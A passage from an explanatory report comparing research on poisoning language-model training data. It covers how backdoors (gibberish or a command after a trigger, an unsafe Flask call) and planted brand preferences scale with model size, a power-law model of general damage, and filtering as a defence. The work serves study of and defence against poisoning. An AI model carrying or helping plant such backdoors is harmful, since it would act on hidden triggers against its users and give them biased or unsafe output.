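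Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor showed the opposite trend, while Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes when they tested gibberish. The three studies are hard to compare directly because the researchers planted different things and varied the amount of poison differently.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison in larger models | Tested after | Effect as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
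| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Same number of documents, larger corpus | Pretraining | Roughly constant |
| Hu and colleagues | Command after a trigger | Same number of documents, same corpus | Post-training | Rises steeply |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference, no trigger | Same rate, larger corpus | Fine-tuning | Falls |

The amount of poison cannot explain why the preference faded. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text at the same poison rate, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the 65-million-parameter one. This difference may explain why, at the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the effect before fine-tuning rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

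Hu and colleagues' generous way of counting successes doesn't explain the disagreement either, because their success rate on a single try also rose steeply with size. The difference in payload is a more likely explanation. Clean text contains many comparisons of well-known companies, and a larger model may learn more from them, but it had nothing similar to counteract the command. The variety of the poison may matter as well. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 handwritten examples for each pair of competitors, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics. A model could memorise a few repeated sentences without forming a preference that survives fine-tuning.

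*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* planted similar preferences, such as for one printer brand over another, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the preferences persisted through post-training. This makes it less likely that model size alone erases a preference. The poison covered 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, with 40 training questions for each.

Fine-tuning experiments have also had mixed results. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the reverse, so the effect of model size may depend on how developers build and train the models.

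For general damage, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured how much randomly corrupted text raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to each model. At comparable points in training, both constants were higher for larger models. Raising C increases the damage, but raising a makes the damage shrink faster as the poison rate falls, so larger models are not necessarily more sensitive when poison is rare. The constants also changed during training.

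Filtering works differently against general damage because the attacker has no small threshold to reach. By the formula, removing 90% of the poison would prevent about 90% of the damage if a is 1, and about 99% if a is 2. Even a filter that misses many files therefore reduces the damage.

The Flask backdoor partly resembles both the preference and the command, because clean files contain a competing safe call but post-training may never correct the unsafe one. To find out which similarity matters more, researchers would have to plant the same number of Flask files in models of several sizes, keep the corpus and post-training the same, and then count the unsafe calls. Until then, a builder can't assume that poisoning a larger model takes more files or fewer.
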